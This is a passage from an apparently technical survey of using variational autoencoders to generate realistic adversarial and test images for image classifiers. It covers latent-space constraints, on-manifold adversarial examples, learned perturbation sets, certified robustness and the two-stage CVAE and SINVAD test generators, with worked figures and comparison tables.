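If two groups of real images have a clear gap between them, a continuous decoder that reaches both groups must also produce images in the gap. Further training can make the transition between the groups steeper, so that it takes up less of the latent space, but cannot remove it. *Vacant Holes* also counts a steep transition as a hole, because one of its two definitions of a hole is that two nearby latent vectors decode to distant images. Random draws seldom land in a narrow transition, but a search guided by the margin could still end up there, because the classifier was not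 trained on such images and may score them poorly.

An image can lie exactly on the manifold and still show the wrong class. For example, closing the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9. The decoder may also have learned to ignore the label y. If decoding the same latent vector z with each of the ten labels always gives the same digit, the images may be realistic, but the labels given to the decoder can't be used as their true classes.

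### Limits on the latent vector

Since the decoder is reliable only where it has been trained, a search needs a limit on z. A common choice is a box, which limits each coordinate separately. Maryam and colleagues used one, clipping vectors to the range of values observed in training. Boxes work poorly in many dimensions because their corners can lie far from any training vector.

If each coordinate of a 32-number latent vector comes from a standard Gaussian, the squared coordinates average 1, so the vector's squared length averages 32 and its length is close to √32, or about 5.7. If each coordinate is instead uniform between −3 and 3, the squared coordinates average 6²/12 = 3, so the squared length averages 96 and the length is close to √96, or about 9.8. Both lengths typically vary by less than 1 from draw to draw, so their distributions hardly overlap. Only about one Gaussian draw in 40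 million has a length of 9.8 or more.

Most vectors in the box have many large coordinates at once, a combination the decoder has almost never received, because Gaussian vectors have a few large coordinates and many small ones. Each coordinate taken alone is within the usual range, since a Gaussian coordinate falls between −3 and 3 in 99.7 per cent of draws. The box also contains 92 per cent of Gaussian vectors.

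A smaller box doesn't solve the problem, as the table shows for 32 dimensions.

| Limit on z | Share of Gaussian draws inside | Average length of a uniform draw inside |
|---|---|---|
| Box, each coordinate within ±3 | 92% | 9.8 |
| Box, each coordinate within ±1.73 | 6% | 5.7 |
| Ball, length at most 7.3 | 99% | 7.1 |

The smaller box contains vectors of the right length but excludes 94 per cent of the vectors the prior would produce. The ball includes almost all of these and leaves out the corners of the large box.

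Under a standard Gaussian prior, requiring a minimum density restricts z to a ball around the origin, since the density depends only on the length of z. If each class instead has its own Gaussian, with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the constraint becomes Σ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ≤ r². This is an ellipsoid centred on the class mean, and it allows more movement along coordinates where the class varies more.

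A ball can still contain holes, because it is based on the prior, not the aggregate posterior. A search that rewards prior density alone will also move towards zero, where the density is highest. The decoder rarely received vectors from that region, since only about one Gaussian draw in 50,000 has a length below 3. Requiring the length to stay near 5.7 avoids this.

Repeated search steps can also move the latent vector outside the ball. If each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to all 32 coordinates, the expected squared length grows by 32 × 0.09, or about 2.9, per step, leaving aside the effect of selection. After ten steps the squared length has grown from 32 to about 61 and the length to 7.8, which is outside the ball, although most coordinates remain well within ±3. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural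 Networks with Generative Models*, avoid this drift by using noise that preserves the latent distribution. One simple way to do this is to replace z by √(1 − s²) z + s n, where n is a fresh Gaussian draw and s, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. If z has the same Gaussian distribution as n, so does the new vector.

### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. Nobody knows the true manifold of a real dataset, so they built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew. To make each image, a program took a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts and randomly moved, sheared, scaled and rotated it. The letter, font and transformation settings completely determine the image, so the program is a perfect decoder.

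They also used three real datasets, which were EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST; Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing; and the CelebA faces. For these they approximated the manifold with VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder also trains against a discriminator, as in a GAN. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. This controls the class more strictly than a CVAE does, because a decoder trained only on 4s has no label input to ignore. However, it requires ten networks for ten digits, and they don't share what they learn about handwriting.

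Their definition requires the label to survive. For an image x of class y, an on-manifold adversarial example is a changed version x̃ such that

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

Here f is the classifier and p is the true distribution of images and labels. An image of a 4 that has been changed until it is more likely to be a 9 is therefore not an adversarial example, even if it looks like real handwriting. Since p is unknown, nobody can directly check that the original label is still the most likely one. Stutz and colleagues relied on the class-specific decoders to ensure this.

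To find such examples they encoded a test image as z and looked for a small change ζ that made the classifier's loss as large as possible:

maximise L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with every coordinate of ζ within ±0.3.

For the learned decoders, they also confined z + ζ to a box of ±2 in ten dimensions. This box does much less harm than the one in 32 dimensions because a uniform draw has a typical length of 3.7, compared with 3.2 for a Gaussian draw. The attack was white-box. For comparison, they ran an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

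An image's distance to the manifold was measured to the nearest point on it. On FONTS, this point was found by searching over the transformation settings with the font and letter fixed. On EMNIST, it was found by projecting the image onto the flat space spanned by its 50 nearest neighbours in the data. For ordinary adversarial examples on FONTS, the nearest point was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was almost the full size of the perturbation. The attack had therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle. The EMNIST measurements agreed, and on-manifold examples lay clearly closer to the manifold than ordinary ones.

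An attack on the pixels may move an image at a right angle to the manifold because a well-trained classifier has a low loss nearly everywhere on the manifold, so moving along it barely changes the loss. The loss must then rise fastest in a direction away from the manifold, and the attack follows that direction.

The FONTS measurement is more convincing than the EMNIST one. On EMNIST, the flat space through 50 neighbours also contains blends of those neighbours that nobody would write, so a short distance to it is only weak evidence that an image is realistic.

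### On-manifold failures as ordinary test errors

An adversarial example that lies on the manifold and keeps its label could have appeared in the test set. Stutz and colleagues concluded that robustness to such examples is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images from the same source. To test this, they trained five classifiers at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly depended on the test error.

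A latent search therefore concentrates on the hardest images and measures something close to accuracy, which is different from resistance to small pixel changes. This difference may help explain why the adversarially trained classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked made so many mistakes on generated digits.

Buzhinsky and colleagues reached a similar result in three image classification case studies, with five classifiers in each. They limited latent changes by their likelihood under a noise distribution, and found that robustness to these changes correlated with accuracy on clean images but not with conventional adversarial robustness. However, the smallest latent change that fooled a conventionally robust classifier altered the image more, both in pixel distance and to the eye. They state that they assume a well-trained decoder turns Gaussian draws into samples from the data distribution,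 an assumption that holes and connectedness put in doubt.

On the harder datasets Stutz and colleagues used, "on-manifold" means only that an image is in the range of their decoder. They report that some letters produced by the VAE-GAN for FONTS were irregular enough to lie off the true manifold. On Fashion-MNIST the link with test error was weaker, because the images they found were not close enough to real errors. On CelebA most of the on-manifold examples weren't very realistic, although the link with test error remained. Training classifiers on the on-manifold examples also gave weaker results on Fashion-MNIST, where the benefit mostly disappeared. It reduced the test error substantially on FONTS, especially with few training images, and still helped on EMNIST.

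Later studies differ on how common such failures are. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports higher success rates for its approximate on-manifold examples than for off-manifold ones. One of its two approximation methods changes the latent vectors of a generative model. The two findings may not conflict, because the comparison depends on how well the generator approximates the manifold and how large a latent change each study allows. A high success rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier is weak or the decoder has produced unrealistic images.

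### Learning which changes to allow

A different use of a CVAE avoids generating whole images from scratch. In Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, the condition is a real image instead of a class label. The training data consist of pairs: an image x and a changed version x̃, such as the same photograph in fog. The CVAE learns to turn x into x̃, with z describing the change. All the changes that an attacker may make to x then form the set

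S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)u, ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

where g is the decoder, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and spread of the prior that the network learns for that image. Since the decoder receives the image itself and only has to modify it, Wong and Kolter report that their results lack the usual VAE blur. In return, someone has to collect the pairs, and the search can reach only changes like those in the pairs.

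They set out two conditions for a good set. The necessary subset condition requires that S(x) contain an image within distance δ of the real x̃, so that the set doesn't miss real changes. The sufficient likelihood condition requires that the real x̃ have at least a given average likelihood under images drawn at random from the set. This second condition matters for anyone who wants to use random draws as extra training data.

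Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained CVAE satisfies both conditions. For the necessary subset condition, suppose that decoding the encoder's latent vectors for a pair gives an average squared error of 4, and that a certain ball holds 95 per cent of those vectors. Some vector in the ball must then have a squared error of at most 4/0.95, or about 4.2, because otherwise the vectors in the ball alone would push the average above 4. The proof then widens the ball to allow for the difference between the encoder's distribution and the image's own prior, which the KL term limits. The bound for random draws is looser by a factor that grows exponentially with the KL term.

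Neither condition guarantees that every image in the set is realistic. Wong and Kolter say that a CVAE's training does not limit the worst error in the ball. Their example is a function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². When a = 100, the function peaks at 100, but its average under a standard Gaussian is at most 0.01. Training reduces average error, so it could leave such a spike in the decoder's error, and an adversarial search looks for such points.

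They searched the ball for the best and worst matches to the real x̃, using rotated, shifted and skewed MNIST digits. The error relative to x̃ was 0.11 for the best image found, 0.54 for a random one and 1.03 for the worst one found. They point out that the last figure is hard to interpret because a good set also contains digits rotated in the opposite direction, which are far from x̃. None of their measures distinguishes a legitimate but different change from an unrealistic image.

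The choice of radius makes it more pressing to know whether decoded images stay on the data manifold. The radius is that of the smallest ball containing the codes of all validation pairs, because too large a set is considered safer than one that leaves out possible attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, this gave a radius of 28, although half the codes lay within 3.9. Code lengths also differed between corruptions. A radius of 5 covered the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data but left out snow, frost and fog. The radius in latent space can therefore determine which kinds of change a test covers as well as how strong they are.

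Within these limits, the method was useful for training. At a radius of 3.9, a classifier trained on worst-case images from the CVAE classified 66.1 per cent of attacked test images correctly. Training directly on the corrupted images gave 37.2 per cent, and standard training gave 17.8 per cent.

### Proving that a whole latent region is safe

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for proving that a given region of a CVAE's latent space contains no failures, and reports full results. Robey, a co-author, later included the method in a dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

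They use the sets of Wong and Kolter, writing the radius as δ, and connect the decoder directly to the classifier f. The result is a single network whose input is the latent vector. The statement to prove for an image x of class y is

if ‖z‖ ≤ δ, then f( G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)z) ) = y.

Existing tools can prove such statements for networks built from straight-line pieces. The decoder, however, ends in a sigmoid for each pixel value, a smooth S-shaped curve that keeps brightness between 0 and 1. An MNIST decoder has 784 of them and a CIFAR-10 decoder has 3,072. Wu and colleagues deal with the curves step by step:

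1. Replace each sigmoid with a region between two straight lines that contains the curve.
2. Ask the verifier whether any allowed z could now lead to a wrong class. If none can, the original statement is also true, because the simplified network allows everything the real one does and more.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, check whether its pixel values lie on the real sigmoid curves. If they do, the failure is real.
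4. If they don't, add a bound made of two straight segments that excludes a false value, and return to step 2.

The tests used latent vectors of eight numbers and allowed 20 minutes per attempt. For some of the changes, the table shows how many of the first 100 correctly classified test images the method could prove safe.

| Dataset and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
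| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how many images can be proved safe. Two classifiers trained with different methods scored 78.7 and 79.5 per cent on sheared digits from the CVAE, but at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could prove 37.0 per cent of the tested images safe for one and 73.8 per cent for the other. A missing proof doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier can get the image wrong, since the verifier may have run out of time. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included the shear problem among its benchmarks.

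Each proof covers every latent vector in the region for one starting image, one decoder and one classifier. The regions are small, though. Even on the more generous reading, in which δ = 0.5 limits each of the eight coordinates separately, only about one in 2,000 draws from the CVAE's prior falls inside. Wu and colleagues also gave the KL term a weight of just 0.01 in training, so the codes of real changes may lie further out than the prior suggests.

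Unrealistic images affect proofs differently from failures. A proof that the classifier labels every image in the region correctly also covers the realistic ones, so a few unrealistic images do not weaken it. They can make the proof impossible to obtain, though, because a classifier cannot be expected to output "4" when the decoder produces a smudge or a 9. Gaps in coverage are more serious for a proof, because the decoder only approximates real sheared digits and the classifier might fail on a real one just outside the decoder's range.

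Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, and that the conditions under which a CVAE provably captures real changes may not hold in practice. They recommend that people inspect both the changes the model has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds. If a counterexample results from a decoder error, it shows where the decoder needs more training data.

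The method also requires the classifier's weights, and it works only for networks much smaller than those in common use. An evaluator with query access can get a weaker, statistical guarantee through randomised smoothing, which Wong and Kolter applied to their latent sets. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise to the latent vector many times, decodes each result, submits the images to the classifier and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the evaluator can guarantee, with a small chance of error, that it stays the same for all latent changes within a certain radius. Wong and Kolter used 10,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of error. With one noise setting on CIFAR-10, they certified 66.1 per cent of test images at a radius of 2.7 and 15.3 per cent at 3.9. The guarantee applies only to the most common answer over the noisy images,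 so the classifier may still fail on any one of them.

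## A two-stage CVAE that generates labelled test images, 2020

Byun and colleagues tested a classifier by generating labelled images in bulk, running them through it and having people check the apparent failures, rather than by proving that a region of latent space is safe. They wanted images that look just like the training data but cause errors, because they considered these more important for testing than visibly altered ones. In their comparison, random sampling from a CVAE did better than a guided search on most counts.

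### Training one CVAE on the latent vectors of another

Their generator consists of two CVAEs. The first learns in the usual way to encode an image x with label y as a latent vector z and to decode it again. Once it is trained, its encoder turns the training images into latent vectors, and these become the training data of the second CVAE. The second encoder maps z and y to another latent vector u of the same length, and the second decoder maps u and y back to z. To make a new image, the evaluator draws u from the standard Gaussian and applies both decoders:

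u → z = G₂(u, y) → x = G₁(z, y).

*Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) introduced the two-stage design, and Byun and colleagues added the labels. The second stage corrects the mismatch between the first encoder's latent vectors and the Gaussian prior.

It may seem odd that a second VAE can match a distribution that the first one could not. Dai and Wipf explain this by what the first VAE gains from better reconstruction. Let d be the number of pixels, r the dimension of the data manifold and γ the variance that the decoder assigns to each pixel. Near a perfect reconstruction, the training cost behaves like

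½ (d − r) ln γ.

MNIST images have 784 pixels. If their manifold had 12 dimensions, halving γ would lower the loss by about 268 nats, provided that the squared reconstruction error also halved. Correcting a 5-nat mismatch between the latent vectors and the prior would lower it by only 5 nats. Training therefore keeps improving the reconstruction but does little to correct the distribution of the latent vectors.

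The second VAE, by contrast, can lower its loss only by matching the distribution better, because its data are vectors of 32 numbers that fill all 32 dimensions, so d − r is zero. The vectors fill the space because the first encoder puts random noise into any unneeded coordinate, and the first decoder learns to ignore that coordinate.

The two stages have to be trained one after the other. When Dai and Wipf trained them together, the results were no better than with a single VAE. They attribute this to the first stage's reconstruction term dominating the training of the second stage's parameters. With separate training, a standard measure of the difference between the latent vectors and a Gaussian fell from 2.85 to 0.43 on MNIST.

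### Learning the decoder's variance to reduce blur

Byun and colleagues also let training set the variance γ, where many VAEs fix it at 1. For an image x with D pixels and a reconstruction x̂, the decoder's part of the cost is

‖x − x̂‖² / (2γ) + (D/2) ln γ + constant.

A smaller γ increases the penalty for errors but lowers the logarithmic term. These two effects balance when γ equals the average squared error per pixel. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) uses this result to calculate the variance directly during training.

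Suppose that half of the otherwise similar sevens in a dataset have a short bar, which turns four pixels from black (0) to white (1). If z doesn't encode whether the bar is present, the decoder minimises the expected squared error by making the four pixels grey (0.5), which leaves an error of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Encoding the bar's presence in z would remove this error but add at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL term. With γ = 1, removing the error lowers the reconstruction term by only 0.5 nats, so the bar stays grey. With γ = 0.01, it lowers the term by 50 nats, so the encoder records the bar and the decoder can draw it sharply.

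Sharper reconstructions do not guarantee better new images, though. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception V3, a network trained on photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then fits a Gaussian to each set of features, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

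Identical statistics give 0, and lower is better. Dai and Wipf report these scores for new images from VAEs without labels:

| Dataset | Variance fixed | Variance learned | Variance learned, with second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52.0 | 54.5 | 12.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.6 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 160.5 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| CelebA | 55.9 | 60.5 | 44.4 |

Learning the variance gave the best reconstructions on all four datasets, but it made new images slightly worse on MNIST and CelebA. A small γ gives the KL term less relative weight, and Rybkin and colleagues warn that samples from the prior may then look unrealistic. Nearly all the benefit came from the second stage on MNIST and from the learned variance on CIFAR-10.

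### The algorithm and its duplicate check

The procedure for collecting N failures is as follows.

1. Start with an empty list of test images and an empty list of latent vectors.
2. Repeat the steps below until the first list holds N images.
3. Draw a class y at random.
4. Choose a latent vector u, either by a random draw or by a search.
5. Decode u and y with the second CVAE to obtain z.
6. Decode z and y with the first CVAE to obtain an image.
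7. Submit the image to the classifier.
8. If the classifier answers y, discard the image and return to step 3.
9. Otherwise, compare u with the stored latent vectors of class y. If one of them lies within a distance k, discard the image as a duplicate.
10. If none does, store the image with its label y, and store u with the same label.

The published pseudocode has two errors in its last two steps. A flag records whether the current image is a duplicate, but the line that resets it runs only when the flag is already off, so the program would never store another image after the first duplicate. The pseudocode also stores the vector u under the class that the classifier predicted. If the classifier mistook a 4 for a 9, u would go into the list for 9s, and later 4s would never be compared with it. An evaluator can fix both errors by resetting the flag before each comparison and storing u under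 the intended class.

The experiments did collect 1,000 failures per run, so either the actual code differed or no duplicates occurred. The second explanation is plausible with random sampling, because two independent draws from a 32-dimensional Gaussian are typically about 8 apart, and only about one pair in 200,000 is less than 4 apart. A search that keeps returning to the same region will produce duplicates much more often.

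The check also assumes that distinct latent vectors give distinct images, which is not true if the decoder ignores some coordinates. Suppose 16 of the 32 numbers in u have no effect on the image. Two vectors that agree on the other 16 would typically be 5.7 apart but still decode to the same image. Comparing the images themselves would catch such pairs. A short latent vector reduces the problem. Byun and colleagues also report that using the fewest coordinates that preserved image quality was key to getting realistic test images, although Dai and Wipf had argued that a VAE copes well with superfluous coordinates. Byun and colleagues started with 64 and went down to 32 when the FID stayed about the same.

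### Searching for uncertain and plausible images

Step 4 can use random draws, or a search that maximises a weighted sum of two terms:

w₁ · (e^σ − 1)/(e^σ + 1) + w₂ · Σ e^(−uᵢ²).

In the first term, σ is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded image. Byun and colleagues measure it with dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. They leave dropout on during the test and run the same image through the network many times, so the outputs vary. Byun's doctoral thesis, *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), develops the method further and defines the uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged scores, −Σ p ln p. If the averaged scores for two classes are 0.5 each, σ is 0.69 and the first term is 0.33. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, σ is 0.33 and the term is 0.16.

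An evaluator who can only query the classifier cannot switch on its dropout, so this search is not a black-box attack. Random sampling needs only the predicted label. With access to the scores, an evaluator could use the entropy of a single prediction, which Byun also considers, though he cautions that a network's output probabilities can be unreliable. Another option is the margin, which has the advantage of depending on the intended label y. Uncertainty does not depend on y, so it is low for a confident mistake and high for an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, even if people can't read that image either.

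The second term is meant to keep u where the decoder is reliable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the prior's density falls by a factor of roughly 3,000 between (1, 1) and (3, 3), and this plausibility term falls from 0.74 to 0.0002.

It works less well in 32 dimensions. The formula adds one term per coordinate, so its maximum is 32, reached when every coordinate is zero, rather than 1 as Byun and colleagues state. Hardly any draws from the prior lie near that point, since their typical distance from it is about 5.7.

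The term also hardly penalises a single extreme coordinate, because it is a sum and not a product. In a companion paper, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) use a product to flag unfamiliar inputs to an aircraft taxiing system. For a vector of 32 numbers, they multiply the factors e^(−uᵢ²/2) and take the 32nd root. The table compares the two scores.

| Latent vector of 32 numbers | Density relative to the zero vector | Sum used in the search | Product with root |
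|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| Typical draw from the prior | 1 in 9 million | about 18.5 | about 0.61 |
| One coordinate at 10, the rest zero | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 31 | 0.21 |

The sum gives a vector with one coordinate at 10 a much higher plausibility than a typical draw, although the decoder has almost certainly never received anything like it. The sum also does little to bring back a coordinate that is far out, since moving it from 4 to 3 adds only 0.0001. The product ranks the vectors in the last two rows correctly, but it is also highest at zero.

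The pull towards zero probably reduces variety. If the search halved every coordinate of a typical vector, two such vectors would be about 4 apart instead of 8, so their images would tend to be more alike and the duplicate check would reject more of them.

The strength of the pull depends on the weights. With ten classes, the uncertainty term cannot exceed 0.82, while plausibility goes up to 32. Moving one coordinate from 1 to 0 adds 0.63 to plausibility, almost twice what the uncertainty term gains when the classifier goes from certainty to a tie between two classes. With equal weights, the search would mostly move toward zero. Byun and colleagues chose the weights by experiment so that neither term dominated.

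They maximise the sum with particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. A set of candidate vectors, the particles, starts at random positions. In each round, particle u moves by a velocity v, which the method updates as

v ← a v + b r₁ (own best − u) + c r₂ (swarm's best − u).

The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random. The weight a keeps the particle moving in its current direction, b pulls it towards the best position it has found, and c pulls it towards the best position any particle has found. This last pull speeds up the search but draws the particles together, which is a drawback when the aim is to collect many different failures.

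### Good digits and clothes, poor photographs

Byun and colleagues trained generators for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet, a set of runway images for an aircraft that taxis by itself. TaxiNet's five classes indicate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centre line.

| Dataset | Length of latent vector | Training time | FID of reconstructions | FID of new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
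| MNIST | 32 | 5 h 21 min | 6.64 | 8.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 8 h 19 min | 17.97 | 23.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 6 h 19 min | 78.06 | 91.49 |
| TaxiNet | 32 | 13 h 42 min | 161.32 | 157.65 |

The new MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes were mostly crisp and matched their labels. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions were so blurred that people could not always recognise the object, and the TaxiNet runway images lost fine texture. Even the reconstructions scored poorly for CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet, so a better way of choosing u would not have solved the problem. Because the generators could not reliably produce realistic images for these two tasks, Byun and colleagues report test results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

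FID is only a rough guide here. Byun and colleagues observed that a dataset with a higher score can look more realistic than one with a lower score. The scores also vary between training runs. The thesis reports 27.71 for new MNIST digits from a conditional generator with the same number of parameters as the one that scored 8.80.

### Which method finds more failures

For each method and dataset, Byun and colleagues collected 1,000 images whose predicted label differed from the intended one. On real validation images, the MNIST classifier was 99.15 per cent accurate and the Fashion-MNIST classifier 92.71 per cent. A person then checked each image and its label, which took 1.7 seconds per digit and 2.0 seconds per item of clothing. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

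| Dataset and method | Images generated | Computing time | Valid failures | Images per valid failure | Valid failures per minute of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 | 10.7 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 | 453 | 116 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 | 6.7 | 23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 | 17.7 | 99 |

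On MNIST, the search needed about a fortieth as many images as random sampling to find each valid failure, but random sampling found nearly seven times as many valid failures per minute. The search is therefore the better choice when the number of images is limited, and random sampling is better when computing time is short.

However, checking takes longer than generating, at about 28 minutes for 1,000 digits, whichever method produced them. With this time included, random sampling yields 19 valid failures per minute on MNIST and 17 on Fashion-MNIST, while the search yields 7 and 10. Random sampling remains ahead because a larger share of the images it returns are valid.

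Whether the search really needs fewer images than random sampling depends on what the count includes. The swarm decodes and evaluates many other vectors before it returns one, and Byun and colleagues do not state whether the number of generated images includes these. It probably doesn't, because they describe it as the number generated before the check for failure, which comes after the search. The search also took about 280 times as long per counted MNIST image as random sampling, although repeated dropout runs could account for some or all of that. If the swarm evaluated more than about 42 images for each one counted, the search would need more images per valid MNIST failure than random sampling. On Fashion-MNIST, three per counted image would be enough.

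The search would still save queries if the evaluator ran it on a surrogate and submitted only the finished images to the target. These experiments didn't test that, because the classifier that guided the search was also the one under test.

The invalid images support the earlier warning that selecting for misclassification also selects for the decoder's errors. Byun and Rayadurgam report that in the same random-sampling run on MNIST, people rejected 337 of the 300,256 images because they were too confusing or did not show the intended digit. These were only 0.11 per cent of all the images, but a third of the apparent failures. With the search, that share rose to 69 per cent on MNIST. Byun and colleagues attribute this loss of realism to the pursuit of uncertainty.

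FID did not reliably show the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the failures found by the search had a slightly better FID than the random ones (66.90 against 69.74), although people accepted fewer of them.

The random run also shows that generated digits cannot replace real ones for measuring accuracy. The classifier's output differed from the intended label for 0.33 per cent of the generated digits, but it misclassified 0.85 per cent of the real validation digits. The CVAE evidently generated difficult digits less often than people write them.

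Byun and colleagues limit their conclusion to the objective they used, and other guided methods have done better. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of restricting a GAN's latent vectors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mixing latent codes and adjusting the mixture by binary search revealed more faults than random truncation and produced more valid and more varied images.

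### Searching without the classifier under test

In his thesis, Byun wanted test images that would remain useful after developers retrained or replaced the classifier. He therefore measured uncertainty with a separate classifier, trained on features from inside the CVAE's decoder. (He calls this "black-box" because the generator never uses the classifier under test, not even through queries.)

He generated 1,000 digits with each of three methods and gave them to four classifiers that were each more than 99 per cent accurate on real digits. The third method used a plain VAE, and the separate classifier supplied the labels. The ranges in the table cover the four classifiers.

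| Method | Valid images | Valid images with the correct label | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, CVAE | 977 | 976 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 2 |
| Search, CVAE | 994 | 888 | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Search, plain VAE | 832 | 327 | 651 to 673 | 139 to 144 |

The CVAE search found almost nothing when it did not use the classifier under test. Byun concludes that uncertainty measured from the decoder's features does not predict failures. He suggests that the best use of a CVAE may be to sample at random and keep the images that the classifier under test gets wrong, as the random method of 2020 did.

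One figure in the second row must be wrong. The classifiers agreed with nearly all the original labels, so if 106 valid images had incorrect labels, the classifiers would have disagreed with about 106 of the corrected labels. Yet Byun reports an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent after correction.

The plain VAE found far more failures, although 78 to 79 per cent of the apparent failures were invalid images or wrong labels. Its latent space contains all ten digits, so a search can end up at the borders between them, where classifiers disagree with people more often. In a CVAE, the label input already fixes the digit, so the search has no such borders to find. This input saves people from labelling each image, but it may also make the images easier to classify.

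## Searches that start from a real image: SINVAD and a CVAE for traffic signs

Byun and colleagues drew latent vectors from the prior, so the decoder alone determined what each test image showed. An evaluator can instead start from a seed, a real image x that people have labelled y and that the classifier also labels y. A CVAE's encoder turns the seed into a latent vector, and the search moves this vector, with y fixed, until the classifier's output is no longer y. A plain VAE also works, because the seed supplies the intended class.

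The label tends to stay the same because the decoder is continuous, so a short step changes the image only a little, and most real images show their class clearly enough that a small change does not alter it. This is an assumption, and Riccio and Tonella (2022) note in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that existing test generators rely on it.

A short search has limited coverage because it explores only images close to those the evaluator already has. If none of the seeds is a 7 with a bar across the stem, the search is unlikely to produce one, whereas a draw from the prior might. But a set of real images contains difficult digits as often as people write them, while the CVAE of Byun and colleagues seemed to produce too few.

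A difficult seed helps only if encoding and decoding preserve what is unusual about it. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, tried VAEs of several sizes and found that those with one or two latent dimensions turned an odd-looking 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9. Photographs were harder to reproduce. Before any search began, a ten-class classifier was right on 67.4 per cent of the original test images, 59.5 per cent of the copies from a large modern VAE and 32.6 per cent of those from a simple one.

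### SINVAD: the nearest image across the boundary

Kang and colleagues call their method SINVAD. They introduced it in a 2020 workshop paper, *SINVAD*, and added a large human study in the 2024 article. It uses a plain VAE, with a latent vector of 400 numbers for MNIST. Starting from a test image x, a genetic algorithm looks for the image x̃ that minimises

f(x̃) = ∞ if the classifier gives x̃ and x the same class, and |E(x̃) − E(x)| otherwise,

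where E is the encoder. The evaluator owns the encoder, so the search needs only the classifier's label. In return it gets no guidance until the label changes, because every image that keeps its class scores equally badly.

The search therefore starts far from the seed and works back towards it. It makes the first candidates by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate of the seed's code. In 400 dimensions, this puts them about 20 from the seed, compared with about 28 between two unrelated draws from the prior. The decoder probably ignores many of the 400 coordinates, which would make the visible change smaller. The search keeps and recombines candidates that have a new label and are a short distance from the seed. Mutation resets some coordinates to the seed's values and adds noise only where a candidate still differs from the seed.

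The images end up close to the classifier's decision boundary. On MNIST, the gap between the two highest class probabilities averaged 0.06, compared with 0.996 for real test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 0.13 and 0.92. On ImageNet-32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes, they were 0.04 and 0.20.

### Confusion as evidence of realism

Kang and colleagues tested indirectly whether the images looked real, by checking whether images that confused a classifier also confused people. They reasoned that a search over pixels can fool a classifier with noise that people overlook, but a search confined to realistic images can confuse a good classifier only with images that really are confusing. If people are confused too, the search space must be close to the space of realistic images.

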